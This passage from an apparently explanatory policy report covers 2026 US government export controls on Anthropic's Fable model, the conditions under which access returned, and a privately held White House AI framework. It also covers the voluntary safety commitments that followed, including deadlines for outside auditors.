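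| Solaiman and colleagues' 2025 access factors | No separate heading | No entry, but restrictions by country count |
| The two openness indexes | No entry | No entry |
| G7 typology | No entry | No entry, but developers should disclose "access conditions" |

Kapoor and colleagues come closest, but they focus on whether the developer can withdraw a model. In June, the Commerce Department withdrew a model against the wishes of its developer, Anthropic. This was possible because Anthropic still controlled the servers.

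It would also help to record what has to happen before access returns. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick who in the administration could restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, including those with downloadable weights.

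Fable was generally available after 1 July, but that label omits the US government's power to restrict it again. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He said Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A European hospital choosing between Fable and a downloadable model might reasonably care more about the risk of losing access than about a few points on a benchmark.

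### What followed

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued in July that the United States still had no trusted, standard process for assessing advanced models and no proportionate remedies for any problems it found. The framework Trump ordered in June was supposed to provide at least the process. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

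The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework and would share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Officials presented the final version to them at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely largely on memory (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Smaller laboratories objected to a review process whose rules they couldn't read (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

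In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set the first deadlines under a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

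Unlike audits and board reviews, which concern how a company manages its models, the June measures determined who could use them. The voluntary framework most directly affects release, and its terms are private. When a developer announces a limited preview, outsiders may therefore not be able to tell whether the company chose the limits or the government asked for them.
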